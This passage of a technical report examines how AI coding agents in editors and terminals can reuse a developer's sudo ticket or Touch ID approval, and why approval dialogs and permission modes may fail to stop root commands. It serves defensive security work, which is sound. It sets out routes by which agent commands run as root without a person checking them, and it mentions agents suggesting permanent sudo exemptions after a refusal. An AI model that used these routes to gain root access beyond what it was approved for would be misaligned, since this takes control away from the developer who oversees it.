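5. The helper passes the password to sudo over a private socket, so the password doesn't appear in the command or the logs.

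Each command gets a new shell, so sudo's cached approval doesn't carry over to the next one and the user has to authenticate again. But `sudo a && sudo b` usually needs only one prompt, because both calls come from the same shell. One approval therefore covers everything the model puts into a single shell command, which may be several steps.

The option works only on Unix-like systems and only when someone is using the interface. It applies only to a plain `sudo` in the command, so a script that calls sudo internally behaves as it did before. Every process that the shell command starts can read the socket's address and a session token, but only the user's own account can reach the socket.

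### How other agents start commands

Whether an agent's commands can use the developer's sudo ticket depends on their session and controlling terminal, which agent documentation rarely covers. The documentation more often covers whether each command gets a new shell, but that isn't enough to determine whether the command can use the ticket.

*Every Bash Command Triggered Touch ID*, a user's post from February 2026, reports that Claude Code started a fresh shell for every command. The user noticed because the shell's startup file fetched keys from a password manager, which asked for a fingerprint each time. These requests had nothing to do with sudo. The post doesn't establish whether the shells stay in the session where the developer started Claude Code, so the developer's sudo ticket may or may not cover their commands.

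The evidence for Codex CLI is better because its source code is public. A copy of one of its components, *codex-utils-pty* (2026), shows that Codex can run a command either in a pseudo-terminal or through pipes. A new pseudo-terminal prevents the command from using the developer's ticket, but pipes alone do not.

Some Codex commands did stay attached to the user's terminal. *Agent IDE*, a modified version of Codex, describes a fix for commands that hung on macOS. Codex had moved them into a new process group, a subdivision of a session, while they still had the user's controlling terminal, so macOS stopped them when they tried to read from the terminal. Sudo's tickets don't depend on process groups, so a sudo command started this way would have matched the developer's ticket unless Codex's sandbox stopped it first.

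On 19 January 2026, Codex's developers made another change, titled "detach non-tty childs". Detaching a process from a terminal normally means giving it a new session. If the change does this, the user's sudo ticket stopped covering commands that Codex runs through pipes.

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, has been able to run commands in a pseudo-terminal since version 0.9.0, according to TestingCatalog's *Google updates Gemini CLI to 0.9.0 with interactive shell*. Google's *Say hello to a new level of interactivity in Gemini CLI* explains that each shell command starts a new process in the pseudo-terminal, using the node-pty library. The user can press Tab to type into the running command, according to Gemini CLI's *Shell tool (`run_shell_command`)*. A Cursor CLI user reported entering a sudo password in the same way, but with a different key, in *Cursor CLI shell interaction*.

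If each command gets its own pseudo-terminal, typing a password for one command creates a sudo ticket that the next command can't use. This holds only when the interactive shell is on. *Shell 工具 (`run_shell_command`)*, a Chinese translation of the documentation, describes a setting for the interactive shell and says the program falls back to an ordinary child process if node-pty isn't available. It isn't clear whether that child process keeps the user's controlling terminal.

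FreeBSD packages GitHub's Copilot CLI with a version of node-pty, which suggests that the program can use pseudo-terminals but doesn't show when it does.

The table also includes two products whose password prompts failed in 2026: Antigravity, Google's code editor for working with agents, and Kiro CLI, Amazon's command-line agent.

| Agent and version or date | Shell | Terminal | Session | Evidence |
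|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor editor 1.3 to 1.5, from July 2025 | An open terminal, or a new one if there is none | Interactive terminal | That terminal's session | Cursor; user reports |
| Cursor editor from 1.6, September 2025, without the legacy setting | Not established | Usually none that sudo can read from | Not established | User reports |
| Cursor CLI, January 2026 | Not established | Not established; separate password prompt | Not established | Cursor |
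| Docker Agent | New for each command | None | Not the user's terminal session | Docker |
| Claude Code, February 2026 | New for each command | Not established | Not established | *Every Bash Command Triggered Touch ID* |
| Codex CLI, before 19 January 2026 | Not established | Pseudo-terminal or pipes | The user's, for at least some commands | *Agent IDE* |
| Codex CLI, from 19 January 2026 | Not established | Pseudo-terminal or pipes | Probably separate | *codex-utils-pty* |
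| Copilot CLI | Not established | Probably a pseudo-terminal | Not established | FreeBSD |
| Gemini CLI from 0.9.0 | New process for each command | Pseudo-terminal if the interactive shell is on | New with a pseudo-terminal; otherwise not established | Google |
| Antigravity from 1.23 | Not established | None that the user can type into | Not established | *Regression*, on Google's forum |
| Kiro CLI 2.2.0, 2026 | Not established | Pseudo-terminal | Not established | iiwaasnet, in *Interactive password prompt broken when sudo-rs is invoked from non-standard PTY setups* |

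A developer on Linux can fill in the missing entries for their own machine. The command `ps -o sid,tty -p $$` prints the session ID and controlling terminal of the shell that runs it. If both values are the same in the developer's shell and the agent's shell, the agent's sudo commands can use the developer's ticket under the default settings. A question mark in place of the terminal means the shell has no controlling terminal. The result may change with an update to the agent program, as it did in Cursor and probably in Codex.

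### Password prompts that hang

Antigravity users, like Cursor users, lost access to a terminal that had been interactive. The opening post of *Regression*, a thread on Google's forum, reported that from version 1.23 nobody could type into the agent's terminal, so commands needing sudo hung or failed. In *Hard-removing terminal visibility wasn't simplification. It was abandoning your real users*, other users said they used to move the agent's terminal into view and grant sudo rights there. One now turned off the agent's command execution and copied each command into an ordinary terminal.

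The problem in Kiro seems to have come from sudo. The GitHub user iiwaasnet ran Kiro CLI 2.2.0 on Ubuntu 26.04, where the `sudo` command runs sudo-rs. The agent ran `sudo -k && sudo whoami`, which cancels any ticket and so forces a password prompt. The prompt hung, and strings of control characters appeared instead of what the user typed.

The same test worked with the original sudo, version 1.9.17, which was also installed on the machine as `sudo.ws`. The fault appeared in two terminal programs, so the terminal was probably not the cause. This is a single report, but it makes a good comparison because only the sudo implementation changed. A developer who upgrades Ubuntu could therefore lose the password prompt even if the agent hasn't changed.

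### What users do when the prompt fails

When an agent's shell has no terminal, the agent can't use the developer's sudo tickets. But if the user also has no way to enter a password, some users will look for a more permanent way to give the agent root access. The forum threads describe several such methods, and most grant more than a ticket would in at least one respect.

A user can give the agent the password itself, which doesn't expire after fifteen minutes and works in any terminal. In *agent-askpass*, jeffqg warns that passwords typed into an agent session end up in conversation logs and session history, and offers a tool that lets the user enter them through a separate terminal. A reply in *Terminal command cancelled passoword or other secret* lists putting the password into the shell command as an option for Copilot in Visual Studio Code, but the shell may save that command in its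 history.

The same reply suggests authenticating once by hand, which creates an ordinary sudo ticket. The reply says Copilot will then remember the approval for the rest of the session, but the advice fails if the ticket expires or the agent runs its next command in another terminal.

A NOPASSWD rule such as the one Cursor's staff suggested is narrower than a ticket in one way, because it covers only the commands it names. But it is much broader in other ways, because it applies in every terminal, to every program running under the user's account, until somebody removes it. A rule that lets an agent install any package with `apt` also lets it run those packages' installation scripts as root, whatever they contain.

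Other users give the agent general root access for a while. The *claude-sudo* script adds a temporary rule that lets Claude Code use sudo without a password, and it logs the commands. It was written for a throwaway machine, where the risk is much smaller. vibe-qa kept a root shell open in `screen`, a program that keeps terminal sessions running in the background, and had Cursor's agent use it. This gives broader access than a ticket, because sudo's rules and timeouts don't apply inside an open root shell.

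In *[Bug] Terminal commands hang permanently on CachyOS (Arch-based)*, an Antigravity user whose commands were hanging found that it sometimes helped to put several of them into a script and run it with sudo. The user then authenticates once for everything in the script, and has to read it first to know what they are approving.

An askpass helper avoids most of these problems. In *Agent Terminal*, a Cursor user posted one that opens an ordinary password window on the Linux desktop. The agent gets neither the password nor a standing exemption. But that window shows only "Sudo Password" or "Enter sudo password:", so the user has to look elsewhere to see which command needs the password.

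Frequent prompts can also lead users to weaken other protections. The Claude Code user whose password manager kept asking for a fingerprint stopped the requests by saving the keys in ordinary files. The user considered this acceptable for local development keys but not for production credentials.

A longer sudo timeout doesn't help an agent that gets a new shell without a terminal for each command. Setting `timestamp_type=global` would help, but it would also let every other program running under the developer's account use the ticket.

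## Agents that type into the user's terminal: Visual Studio Code

Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, has a panel of terminals where developers run their own commands. In April 2026, Microsoft gave the editor's agent the ability to type into those terminals too. An agent that types into the developer's shell can use the developer's sudo ticket, whatever the ticket type, while the default settings prevent this for an agent whose shell runs in its own session.

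### How the agent gained access to open terminals

Visual Studio Code's agent is GitHub Copilot, which has been included with the editor since version 1.116. To run a command, the model requests a tool called `run_in_terminal`. The harness gives the model each tool's description and request format, according to Microsoft's *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code* (2026), and some tools need the user's confirmation. The command then runs in one of the editor's terminals, which the user can open and watch.

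Before April, the agent could read the output of a command in a background terminal but couldn't send input to it. If a command took too long, moved to the background and then asked a question, the agent couldn't answer. Version 1.115, released on 8 April, added the `send_to_terminal` tool, which lets the agent send that input. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.115* (2026) gives the example of an SSH login that times out at the password prompt, after which the agent can still send "the required input". The model would need to have the password to do this. Six weeks later, Microsoft changed how the editor handles such prompts.

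Version 1.116 followed on 15 April and no longer limited the agent to background terminals. According to Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.116* (2026), the agent can read from and write to "any terminal visible in the terminal panel", including one with a running script. GitHub (2026), in its summary of the April releases, described this as access to "any open terminal". These terminals include one the developer opened by hand and used for sudo a few minutes earlier.

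### One ticket for two writers

Suppose the developer opens a terminal in the panel. Its shell is process 410, which leads session 410 on `pts/3`, and sudo's timeout is 15 minutes.

1. At 10:00, the developer types `sudo systemctl restart nginx` and touches the fingerprint reader. Sudo writes a ticket for this terminal and session.
2. At 10:06, the model requests `send_to_terminal` with the text `sudo apt-get install libpq-dev` and the same terminal as its target.
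3. The editor asks the developer to confirm, unless its settings allow the text without confirmation.
4. The editor writes the text to the master end of the pseudo-terminal, where it also writes the developer's keystrokes.
5. The shell reads the line and starts sudo.
6. Sudo finds a matching ticket that is six minutes old. It installs the package as root without asking for a fingerprint, and the ticket is now valid until 10:21.

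| What sudo can compare | Developer's command | Agent's command |
|---|---|---|
| User ID | 1000 | 1000 |
| Terminal | `pts/3` | `pts/3` |
| Session | 410 | 410 |
| Start time of the session leader | When process 410 started | When process 410 started |
| Parent process | 410 | 410 |

The two commands match in every row, so neither the `tty` nor the `ppid` ticket type can distinguish them. OpenBSD's `kernel` type can't either, because both commands come from the same terminal.

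A ticket for a terminal is useful only if the person who authenticated there is also the one typing, which sudo cannot check. An extra field in the ticket wouldn't solve the problem, because the developer's keystrokes and the agent's commands both reach the shell through the editor. Even if the kernel recorded which process wrote each line, it would record Visual Studio Code for both. Only the editor has the information needed to tell them apart.

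Since version 1.121, the editor has passed on some of that information by setting an environment variable, `VSCODE_AGENT`, for commands that the agent starts. According to Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.121* (2026), the variable is meant to let command-line tools turn off progress animations or skip questions that would block an agent. Sudo's tickets have no field for it. It would also be a weak security check, because a process can remove it from its own environment, and a shell that the developer opened earlier probably doesn't have it.

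An agent that types into an open terminal may be able to use more than a sudo ticket. If a root shell is running there, the agent's commands run as root without a ticket. If the developer has logged in to a server over SSH, the text goes to the server's shell, where the developer may have a second ticket from the server's own sudo. If the developer has started a program with sudo, such as a database prompt, that program accepts the agent's input and runs it with the program's existing rights.

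Developers can avoid most of this by running their own sudo commands in a terminal program outside the editor, which `send_to_terminal` doesn't reach. In a shared terminal, they can run `sudo -k` before the agent starts work or set the timeout to zero.

### Confirmation and automatic approval

By default, the user must explicitly approve terminal commands, and Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development* describes a dialog that shows the exact command. There is less evidence that `send_to_terminal` requires approval. NTCompatible, a software news site, says the tool executes commands "with user confirmation", but Microsoft's release notes for 1.115 and 1.116 don't mention a confirmation for it.

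If the dialog appears and the developer reads it, it adds consent to a specific command, which a sudo ticket lacks. The ticket matters much more when no dialog appears.

Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes three permission levels for a session with the agent:

- *Manual permissions* is the default. The user confirms every action that no rule or saved approval covers.
- *Assisted permissions* uses a second model to judge each request. The user confirms only the requests it doesn't approve.
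- *Allow all* runs everything without confirmation.

Another mode, Autopilot, approves everything, retries after errors and answers questions that would otherwise stop the work. Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Updates Boost AI Agents, Terminal Control and Copilot Workflow* (2026) notes that version 1.124 turned Autopilot on by default in June. Microsoft's documentation still lists manual permissions as the default, so the June change probably made Autopilot available without selecting it for new sessions. In the separate Agents window, however, sessions that work in their own copy of the project's files (a Git worktree) always use Allow all.

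With manual permissions, the setting `chat.tools.terminal.autoApprove` contains the rules for terminal commands. A rule set to `true` lets a command run without a dialog, and `false` requires one. Microsoft's *AI settings reference* lists the commands that need approval by default: `rm`, `rmdir`, `del`, `kill`, `curl`, `wget`, `eval`, `chmod`, `chown` and PowerShell's `Remove-Item`. The list doesn't include `sudo`.

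This omission makes no difference at first, because the editor also asks about a command that has no rule, unless it is a common read-only one. It can matter once the developer starts choosing "Always Allow" in the dialog. That choice may cover the beginning of a command, whatever arguments follow it. If the developer accepts `sudo apt-get` in this way, the agent can later install any other package without a dialog, and with a valid ticket, without a fingerprint either. An explicit rule prevents this, because `false` takes precedence over `true` and over approvals for the current session:

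```
"chat.tools.terminal.autoApprove": {
  "sudo": false
}
```

The rule triggers an approval prompt but doesn't block the command, and it has no effect under Allow all. It also misses scripts that call sudo internally, because the editor checks the command line and not the script's contents. Microsoft calls automatic approval a "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", and warns that disguised commands can bypass the rules.

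Zed, another code editor with an agent, has a stronger kind of rule called `always_confirm`, which requires the user's confirmation regardless of other settings. The example in Zed's *Tool Permissions* is meant for sudo, but its pattern, `sudo\s+/`, matches only when a slash follows the space. It would match `sudo /usr/sbin/reboot` but not `sudo apt-get install libpq-dev`, for which Zed would use its default for terminal commands. Removing the slash from the pattern would make it match both.

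Version 1.120 of Visual Studio Code, released on 13 May, added risk badges to the confirmation dialog. A model writes one sentence about the command and assigns it a level, which Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.120* (2026) defines as follows:

| Badge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Safe (green) | Reads files or prints output without changing anything |
| Caution (orange) | Changes the project, installs packages or sends data over the network |
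| Review carefully (red) | Does something that may be hard or impossible to undo |

The badges are experimental, but the editor shows them by default. Their definitions don't mention root. By their wording, `sudo apt-get install libpq-dev` and `npm install` both get an orange badge because they install packages, although `npm install` normally runs with only the developer's own rights. The one-sentence explanation may still point out the difference. The badges appear only in dialogs, so they don't help in sessions that use Allow all.

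### Password prompts and the tickets they create

Before version 1.116, VS Code sent each piece of terminal output to a model, which judged whether the command was waiting for input. Microsoft removed this step because it was slow and used extra tokens. After that, the agent either answered prompts itself with `send_to_terminal` or passed the question to the user, who could press a "Focus Terminal" button and type the answer in the terminal. The button was meant for input such as passwords, but the release notes don't mention a rule against the agent trying to answer a password prompt itself.

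That rule came with version 1.121 on 20 May. Flores, in *VS Code Weekly*, dates it to 1.120 and names sudo, SSH and GitHub's login command among the prompts the editor detects. The official notes for 1.120 don't list the feature, while those for 1.121 have a section on it. Flores also lists a menu for choosing the context size under 1.120 that the official notes for that version omit, so the post may draw on a test version or draft notes. GitHub (2026) includes the feature in a summary of versions 1.120 to 1.123 without saying which version introduced it.

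Since version 1.121, Visual Studio Code has intercepted prompts for passwords, passphrases, PINs and verification codes in commands the agent runs. With the default permissions, it offers to take the user to the terminal to type the secret themselves. If the session approves commands automatically, the editor cancels the command and tells the model not to try again or ask for the secret.

This keeps the password out of the conversation, the model's input and any stored chat history, which is a clear improvement on the SSH example from April. But sudo creates the same ticket whether the user typed the password in a terminal they opened or in one the editor brought to the front. The agent can then use that ticket to run its next sudo command without the password.

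The editor can intercept a prompt only if sudo displays one, and a valid ticket stops sudo from doing so. The protection therefore depends on the ticket as well as on the permission level:

| Permissions | No valid ticket in the terminal | Valid ticket in the terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The user confirms the command, then types the password | The user confirms the command |
| Allow all or Autopilot | The editor cancels the command at the password prompt | The command runs as root without any check by a person |

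Under Allow all, an agent can still get root access after the editor cancels its first sudo command, though a developer who sees the cancellation may conclude that it can't. If the developer then runs sudo in a terminal that the agent can write to, the agent's next sudo command there will succeed. The same can happen if the developer types a password for one command under manual permissions and then switches the session to Allow all, because the switch doesn't cancel the ticket.

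Fingerprints may also bypass the interception. Microsoft's list covers only secrets that the user types, so the editor might not show a dialog when the user touches the fingerprint reader. The touch would still create an ordinary sudo ticket.

As of 1.121, the editor also closes the agent's background terminals when their commands finish, which makes any `tty` tickets for them useless. If the user has pressed "Show" on a terminal, however, it stays open, and any ticket for it remains valid until the timeout.

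### The Copilot harness since October 2026

The default for new sessions changed again in the autumn, when version 1.143 switched it to what Microsoft calls the Copilot harness, according to Releasebot's *Visual Studio Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of Microsoft's notes. The shared terminals described above belong mainly to the older Local harness, which runs inside the editor window.

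A session with the Copilot harness runs commands in its own shell tool. Microsoft's *Use tools with agents* says the controls for integrated terminals apply to the Local harness and "compatible integrated-terminal tools", not to the default Copilot shell. The harness runs in the Agent Host, which Microsoft's *Agent Host architecture* describes as a process separate from any editor window. The Copilot runtime is a child process of that host, according to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Host for persistent, portable agent sessions* (2026).

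Microsoft doesn't discuss sudo here, but the process tree makes it fairly clear that, with the default ticket type, a ticket from the developer's terminal panel doesn't cover commands run by the Agent Host. The host isn't a descendant of the panel's shell, so its commands can't belong to that shell's session. A host that the developer starts by typing `code agent host` in a terminal may be an exception. If neither the host nor its shell tool starts a new session, the agent's commands will match a ticket from that terminal.

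Some confirmations in the Local harness let developers edit a command before it runs, so they could change `sudo` to `sudo -k`, which forces a fresh check and leaves no new ticket. Terminal confirmations in the new Copilot harness don't allow editing, so developers have to skip the command and tell the agent what to change.

Shared terminals are still available. Microsoft's *Choose an agent harness* gives February 2027 as the removal date for the Local harness, which users can select until then if their organisation permits.

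Since version 1.144, released on 28 October, Copilot can also operate desktop applications on macOS and Windows. This feature, called computer use, is off by default and needs permission to access applications. If a developer on a Mac gives the agent access to a terminal program, the agent could in principle type into one of its windows and use that window's sudo ticket. Keeping sudo in a terminal outside the editor would then no longer separate the developer's commands from the agent's.

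### Terminals with built-in agents

Some terminal programs now have a built-in agent. Microsoft (2026) announced one such program, Intelligent Terminal, in June. It has a pane for Copilot or another agent that can detect errors and suggest fixes. Warp also has a built-in agent. In either product, a separate pane for the conversation doesn't show which shell runs the agent's commands, and an update could change which shell is used, as happened in Visual Studio Code.

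On Linux or macOS, a user can check whether the agent shares their shell by running `echo $$`, which prints the shell's process ID, and then having the agent run the same command. If the two numbers match, the agent is typing into the user's shell, and both `tty` and `ppid` tickets will cover its sudo commands. If they differ, the agent has another shell, but that shell may still be in the user's session, where a `tty` ticket would cover the agent's sudo commands.

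## Touch ID for sudo on macOS

On a Mac with a fingerprint reader, sudo can show a Touch ID dialog instead of asking for a password in the terminal. A touch creates the same ticket as a password, so later sudo commands may run without another touch or password. macOS displays the dialog outside the terminal, so it may also appear for an agent whose shell has no terminal, where a password prompt would fail.

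### pam_tid and sudo_local

Touch ID came to the MacBook Pro in 2016 and worked in graphical dialogs, but not for sudo. According to Hacklines' *sudo with TouchID and Apple Watch, even inside tmux* (2020), people installed modified versions of sudo or extra PAM modules until someone pointed out on Twitter in 2017 that macOS already included a suitable module, `pam_tid.so`. Adding one line to `/etc/pam.d/sudo` turned it on.

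System updates replaced that file with Apple's stock version, so users had to add the line again each time. Some gave up, and one of them wrote Six Colors' *In macOS Sonoma, Touch ID for sudo can survive updates*.

macOS Sonoma fixed this in 2023 with a second file, `/etc/pam.d/sudo_local`, which the main file includes. Updates leave the second file alone, as Apple's *What’s new for enterprise in macOS Sonoma* confirms. Touch ID for sudo is still off by default. Apple supplies a template in which a `#` disables the line for pam_tid, and an administrator has to copy the template to `sudo_local` and delete the `#`.

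Creating the file requires root. On macOS 26, changing PAM files also requires the user's authorization or a suitable management profile, according to EventSentry's *The macOS system must enforce multifactor authentication for privilege escalation*. So an agent with a valid ticket may be unable to change how sudo authenticates without the user noticing, though a terminal program that already has full disk access might not trigger an authorization request.

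### Touch, smart card, password

Harrington, in *Using Touch ID for sudo in macOS Sonoma*, lists the contents of both files. With Touch ID turned on, the `auth` lines are these (the comments beside them are not Apple's):

```
# /etc/pam.d/sudo
auth  include     sudo_local            # reads the second file
auth  sufficient  pam_smartcard.so      # smart card
auth  required    pam_opendirectory.so  # password

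# /etc/pam.d/sudo_local
auth  sufficient  pam_tid.so            # Touch ID
```

PAM works through them in order:

1. It opens `sudo_local` and runs pam_tid, which asks for a touch. If the touch succeeds, authentication is complete and PAM skips the other `auth` lines in both files.
2. Otherwise it runs pam_smartcard, which accepts a smart card that the user has paired with the account. Most users have no such card, so PAM moves on without their noticing.
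3. It runs pam_opendirectory, which asks for the account's password.

The main file also has `account`, `password` and `session` lines, which matter less. The `account` line uses pam_permit, which always succeeds, so it never refuses an authenticated user. The `password` line is for changing passwords, which sudo doesn't do.

The word `sufficient` means that sudo accepts either a fingerprint or the password. Touch ID for sudo is therefore mainly a convenience, although it also means users type their password less often where another program could record it.

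Clicking Cancel in the dialog doesn't stop the command. Cancelling makes pam_tid fail, but under its rules PAM ignores the failure, and sudo then prompts for the password. To stop the command, a developer who sees an unexpected dialog has to cancel it and then leave the password prompt unanswered, or interrupt the command.

Changing `sufficient` to `required` in `sudo_local` would make sudo require both a touch and either a smart card or a password. But sudo would then stop working wherever Touch ID is unavailable, such as over SSH, and the user would need another way to become root to undo the change.

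### From the command to the dialog and back

Suppose an agent runs `sudo xcode-select --switch /Applications/Xcode.app`, which changes the Mac's active set of developer tools.

1. Sudo finds a rule that permits the command but no valid ticket, so it calls PAM.
2. PAM runs pam_tid, which requests an authorization right from macOS. A right is a named permission with conditions attached, and the one for sudo is called `com.apple.security.sudo`.
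3. The Security Server, a background program, checks the conditions. If the user has to authenticate, it has another program, the Security Agent, show the dialog.
4. The user touches the reader. The Secure Enclave, a separate processor for sensitive data, compares the fingerprint with the stored ones and returns only a yes or no, as 9to5Mac explains.
5. The answer goes back through macOS to pam_tid, and PAM reports success to sudo.
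6. Sudo writes a ticket and runs `xcode-select` as root.

Apple's *Authorization Services* describes the third step and says that the requesting program never handles the user's credentials, so no secret passes through an agent's shell or ends up in the conversation log.

pam_tid very likely uses the authorization right `com.apple.security.sudo`, judging by the right's name and Apple's dialog texts for it. DssW's *com.apple.security.sudo* lists two conditions for the right in macOS 10.13 and 10.14. The requesting program needs an entitlement, which is a permission built into its code signature, and the owner of the login session has to authenticate.

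The first condition may matter to developers who install a newer sudo from a package manager. Quinn, an engineer in Apple's developer support, found a similar restriction on a more general right for administrator tasks. For that right, macOS offers Touch ID only if Apple signed the requesting program, and otherwise always asks for a password. A sudo from a package manager could therefore fail to offer Touch ID on a Mac where Apple's copy does.

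### What the dialog shows

The Eclectic Light Company's *How to recognise a genuine password request* (2025) describes the parts of a Touch ID dialog:

- a fingerprint icon with a small icon of the requesting program on top
- the program's name in bold
- a general statement of the purpose
- an instruction to use Touch ID or enter the password
- two buttons, "Use Password…" and "Cancel"

The layout changed slightly in macOS 26 (Tahoe), which aligns the icon and text to the left.

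The dialog does not show the command because Apple's source file *authorization.prompts.strings* fixes the sentences for these dialogs, and macOS fills in only the name of the program. For older MacBook Pros with a Touch Bar, a small screen above the keyboard, Apple describes the purpose of the sudo right as "Execute a command as administrator". The dialog's sentence is therefore probably close to "sudo is trying to execute a command as administrator". Apple labels the button for the sudo right "Allow".

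According to Apple's source code, the part of macOS that prepares the dialog passes on the requesting program's path, process ID and user ID, and whether Apple signed it. But the requesting program is sudo, whichever terminal or agent started it, and these details don't include sudo's arguments. If a developer runs sudo in one window while an agent runs it in another, the two dialogs should look the same.

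The dialog also appears on top of whatever the developer is doing, so if the agent's shell is hidden, the command might not be visible on the screen.

An agent's sudo command produces a genuine dialog, so the developer would have to look at the agent's window or log to find out what the request is for. The Eclectic Light Company's advice doesn't help here because it is about telling real dialogs from fakes. For example, the company notes that a genuine dialog shakes when the fingerprint reader doesn't recognise the finger, which is hard to forge.

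Third-party modules don't necessarily show more. The installation notes in MacPorts' *pam-touchid* let the administrator choose the dialog's text, but as a fixed phrase in the PAM file, such as "execute a command as root". (yasyf, in *cc-sudo*, offers a separate tool for agents whose Touch ID prompt does include the exact command.)

### The ticket after a touch

Apple's copy of *sudoers(5)* gives a default timeout of 5 minutes and a default ticket type of `tty`, with a parent-process ticket if there is no terminal. These match the original sudo's defaults. On a Mac, the ticket files are in `/var/db/sudo/ts`, one level below MITRE ATT&CK's older path, `/var/db/sudo`.

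A touch leaves the same ticket as a password, so sudo doesn't require a touch for every command even with Touch ID on. A developer who expects a dialog for every root command could easily miss an agent using the ticket, because nothing appears on the screen.

As with passwords, sudo requires a touch for every command only if the timeout is zero or `sudo -k` comes before each command. The `ppid` ticket type may not be available on a managed Mac, because the US defence rule in STIG Viewer's *The macOS system must configure sudoers timestamp type* (2026) permits only `tty`.

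### Touch ID prompts for agents without a terminal

When an agent's shell has no terminal, sudo can't ask for a password and normally exits with an error. On a Mac with pam_tid turned on, it may show a Touch ID dialog first. Apple's manual pages don't describe this case, so it is an inference from three facts:

- Sudo doesn't need a terminal in order to start. A setting called `requiretty` would make it refuse to run without one, but this is off by default on macOS.
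- PAM runs pam_tid before the module that asks for a password.
- pam_tid gets its answer from a system dialog and doesn't read anything from the terminal.

The dialog also requires access to the user's *login session*, macOS's term for everything belonging to one graphical login. This differs from the sessions whose IDs sudo stores in its tickets. If a developer starts an agent from an ordinary terminal window, the agent's shell should still belong to the login session, even if the agent program used `setsid` to detach the shell from the terminal. The case of the Claude Code user whose password manager asked for a fingerprint in every new shell partly supports this. Those requests didn't come from sudo, but they show that a command in an agent's shell can bring up a fingerprint request on the developer's screen.

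If the user touches the reader, the command runs as root. If the user cancels, PAM moves on to the password step and sudo fails with the same missing-terminal error that Cursor users reported in *Regression*. The agent sees only the error and may suggest a permanent workaround, such as a NOPASSWD rule, even though the user meant to refuse the command.

The sudo ticket created by a Touch ID approval depends on the agent's shell. In this example, neither shell has a terminal, the timeout is 5 minutes, and the user approves every dialog. The ticket rules come from the manuals, but the dialogs are inferred and have not been tested.

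| Time | Agent's command | One long-lived shell (process 481) | New shell for each command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | `sudo` with a command | Dialog; ticket for parent 481 | Dialog; ticket for parent 481 |
| 10:02 | `sudo` with another command | No dialog; same ticket renewed | Dialog; ticket for parent 493 |
| 10:04 | A script that calls sudo | Dialog; ticket for the script's shell | Dialog; ticket for the script's shell |
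| 10:06 | `sudo` with a third command | No dialog; first ticket is 4 minutes old | Dialog; ticket for parent 507 |

One touch can therefore cover most of the agent's root commands if the agent runs them in a long-lived shell. If it starts a new shell for each command, the user gets nearly one dialog per command, unless each shell replaces itself with sudo and the session stays the same.

Frequent dialogs can also lead users to approve requests without checking them, because the dialogs all look alike and a touch takes less effort than reading a log. In Anthropic's experiment, testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as they answered more prompts, even though those prompts showed the command.

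A developer can check how their agent behaves by running `sudo -K` to cancel all tickets, then asking the agent to run `sudo true` twice, in separate commands. The `true` command does nothing, so this is safe. If only one dialog appears, the second command used the first one's ticket. If sudo fails without a dialog, the agent's shell probably can't reach Touch ID.

Some agent programs call `sudo -n`, which doesn't show the Touch ID dialog unless an administrator has turned on `noninteractive_auth`. According to the manual, this setting is for authentication methods that need no interaction, but since pam_tid doesn't use the terminal, it might show its dialog anyway.

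Apple's manual gives the same PAM list for `sudo -A`, which uses an askpass helper, as for ordinary sudo. The Touch ID dialog should therefore appear first, and the helper should start only if the touch fails. So a developer who has set up a password prompt in the agent's own interface may see a system dialog instead.

### Where Touch ID doesn't appear

When Touch ID isn't available, the location of the password prompt helps explain why. If `Password:` appears in the terminal without a dialog before it, pam_tid either isn't turned on or couldn't show its dialog. If a graphical window appears with only a password field, pam_tid is working but macOS hasn't offered the fingerprint option.

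An agent without a terminal can't get past a password prompt in the terminal. If the prompt appears in a graphical window instead, the user can type the password there, and the command can then continue.

MiWorkspace's *Sudo now with Touch ID* describes the "Use Password…" button as a way to type the password into Terminal, while iDownloadBlog's *How to enable Touch ID for Terminal on a Mac* shows it leading to a password dialog. Different macOS versions may explain the discrepancy.

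**tmux and screen** keep terminal sessions running after the user disconnects or logs out. To do so, they run outside the login session, where Touch ID is unavailable, so sudo prompts for a password in the terminal. Hacklines notes that Apple modified the copy of screen it shipped with macOS to stay attached to the login session, so the problem mainly affects tmux and versions of screen from elsewhere.

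A third-party module, *pam_reattach*, moves the sudo process into the active login session before pam_tid runs. On a Mac with an Apple chip and the package manager Homebrew, `sudo_local` would contain:

```
auth       optional       /opt/homebrew/lib/pam/pam_reattach.so
auth       sufficient     pam_tid.so
```

If the first module is marked `optional`, PAM continues to Touch ID or the password even when that module fails, so a bug in the module is less likely to lock the user out of sudo. But sudo runs the module as root, and Homebrew's directory usually belongs to the developer's account, so any program running as the developer could alter a module installed there. An administrator should make sure that only root can change the module's file and the directories above it.

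pam_reattach can also make an agent's requests harder to identify. An agent in tmux may keep working after the developer has closed the window, and its sudo commands can then bring up a dialog when no terminal on the screen shows where they came from.

**iTerm2.** In early 2019, users of this terminal program reported that version 3.2.8 prompted for a password where Apple's Terminal still offered Touch ID. *Touch ID no longer works with iTerm2 3.2.8 for sudo* reports this on macOS 10.14.3. Setting "Allow sessions to survive logging out and back in" to "No" in iTerm2's advanced settings restores Touch ID. The cause is probably the same as with tmux, since a shell that survives a logout can't depend on the login session.

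pam_tid is designed not to show a dialog when the user has connected remotely, such as over SSH, because the user can't reach the fingerprint reader and somebody else might be sitting at the Mac. It can fail to detect a remote connection that goes through tmux or screen. With pam_reattach installed, a remote user's command could then bring up a dialog on the Mac's display, where another person might approve it.

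The `ignore_ssh` option of pam_reattach reduces this risk by making the module do nothing if it finds environment variables that SSH sets. However, a shell keeps the environment it started with. If a developer starts a tmux shell at the Mac and later connects to it over SSH, that shell may have none of these variables, and the option would not detect the connection.

**Closed lids and docks.** A laptop's built-in Touch ID reader can't be used when the lid is closed. According to the Eclectic Light Company, macOS offers the Touch ID dialog only if a keyboard with Touch ID is connected, and Touch ID on a separate keyboard works only with Macs that have Apple chips. Otherwise, the user has to enter a password.

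Even with the lid open, some docks that use DisplayLink, a technology for connecting displays over USB, can make macOS show a password window instead of a Touch ID prompt. macOS apparently misidentifies the DisplayLink driver as remote control of the screen.

Screen recording can have the same effect. Time Doctor's *Touch ID Not Working When Screen Recording Is Active*, from a company that sells employee-monitoring software, reports that sudo fell back to a password during recording in the company's own tests, and that screen sharing can cause this too. An agent that operates desktop applications usually has to capture the screen, so it might also prevent the Touch ID prompt from appearing. A developer who relies on the touch as a presence check would then get a password prompt, which is a weaker check.

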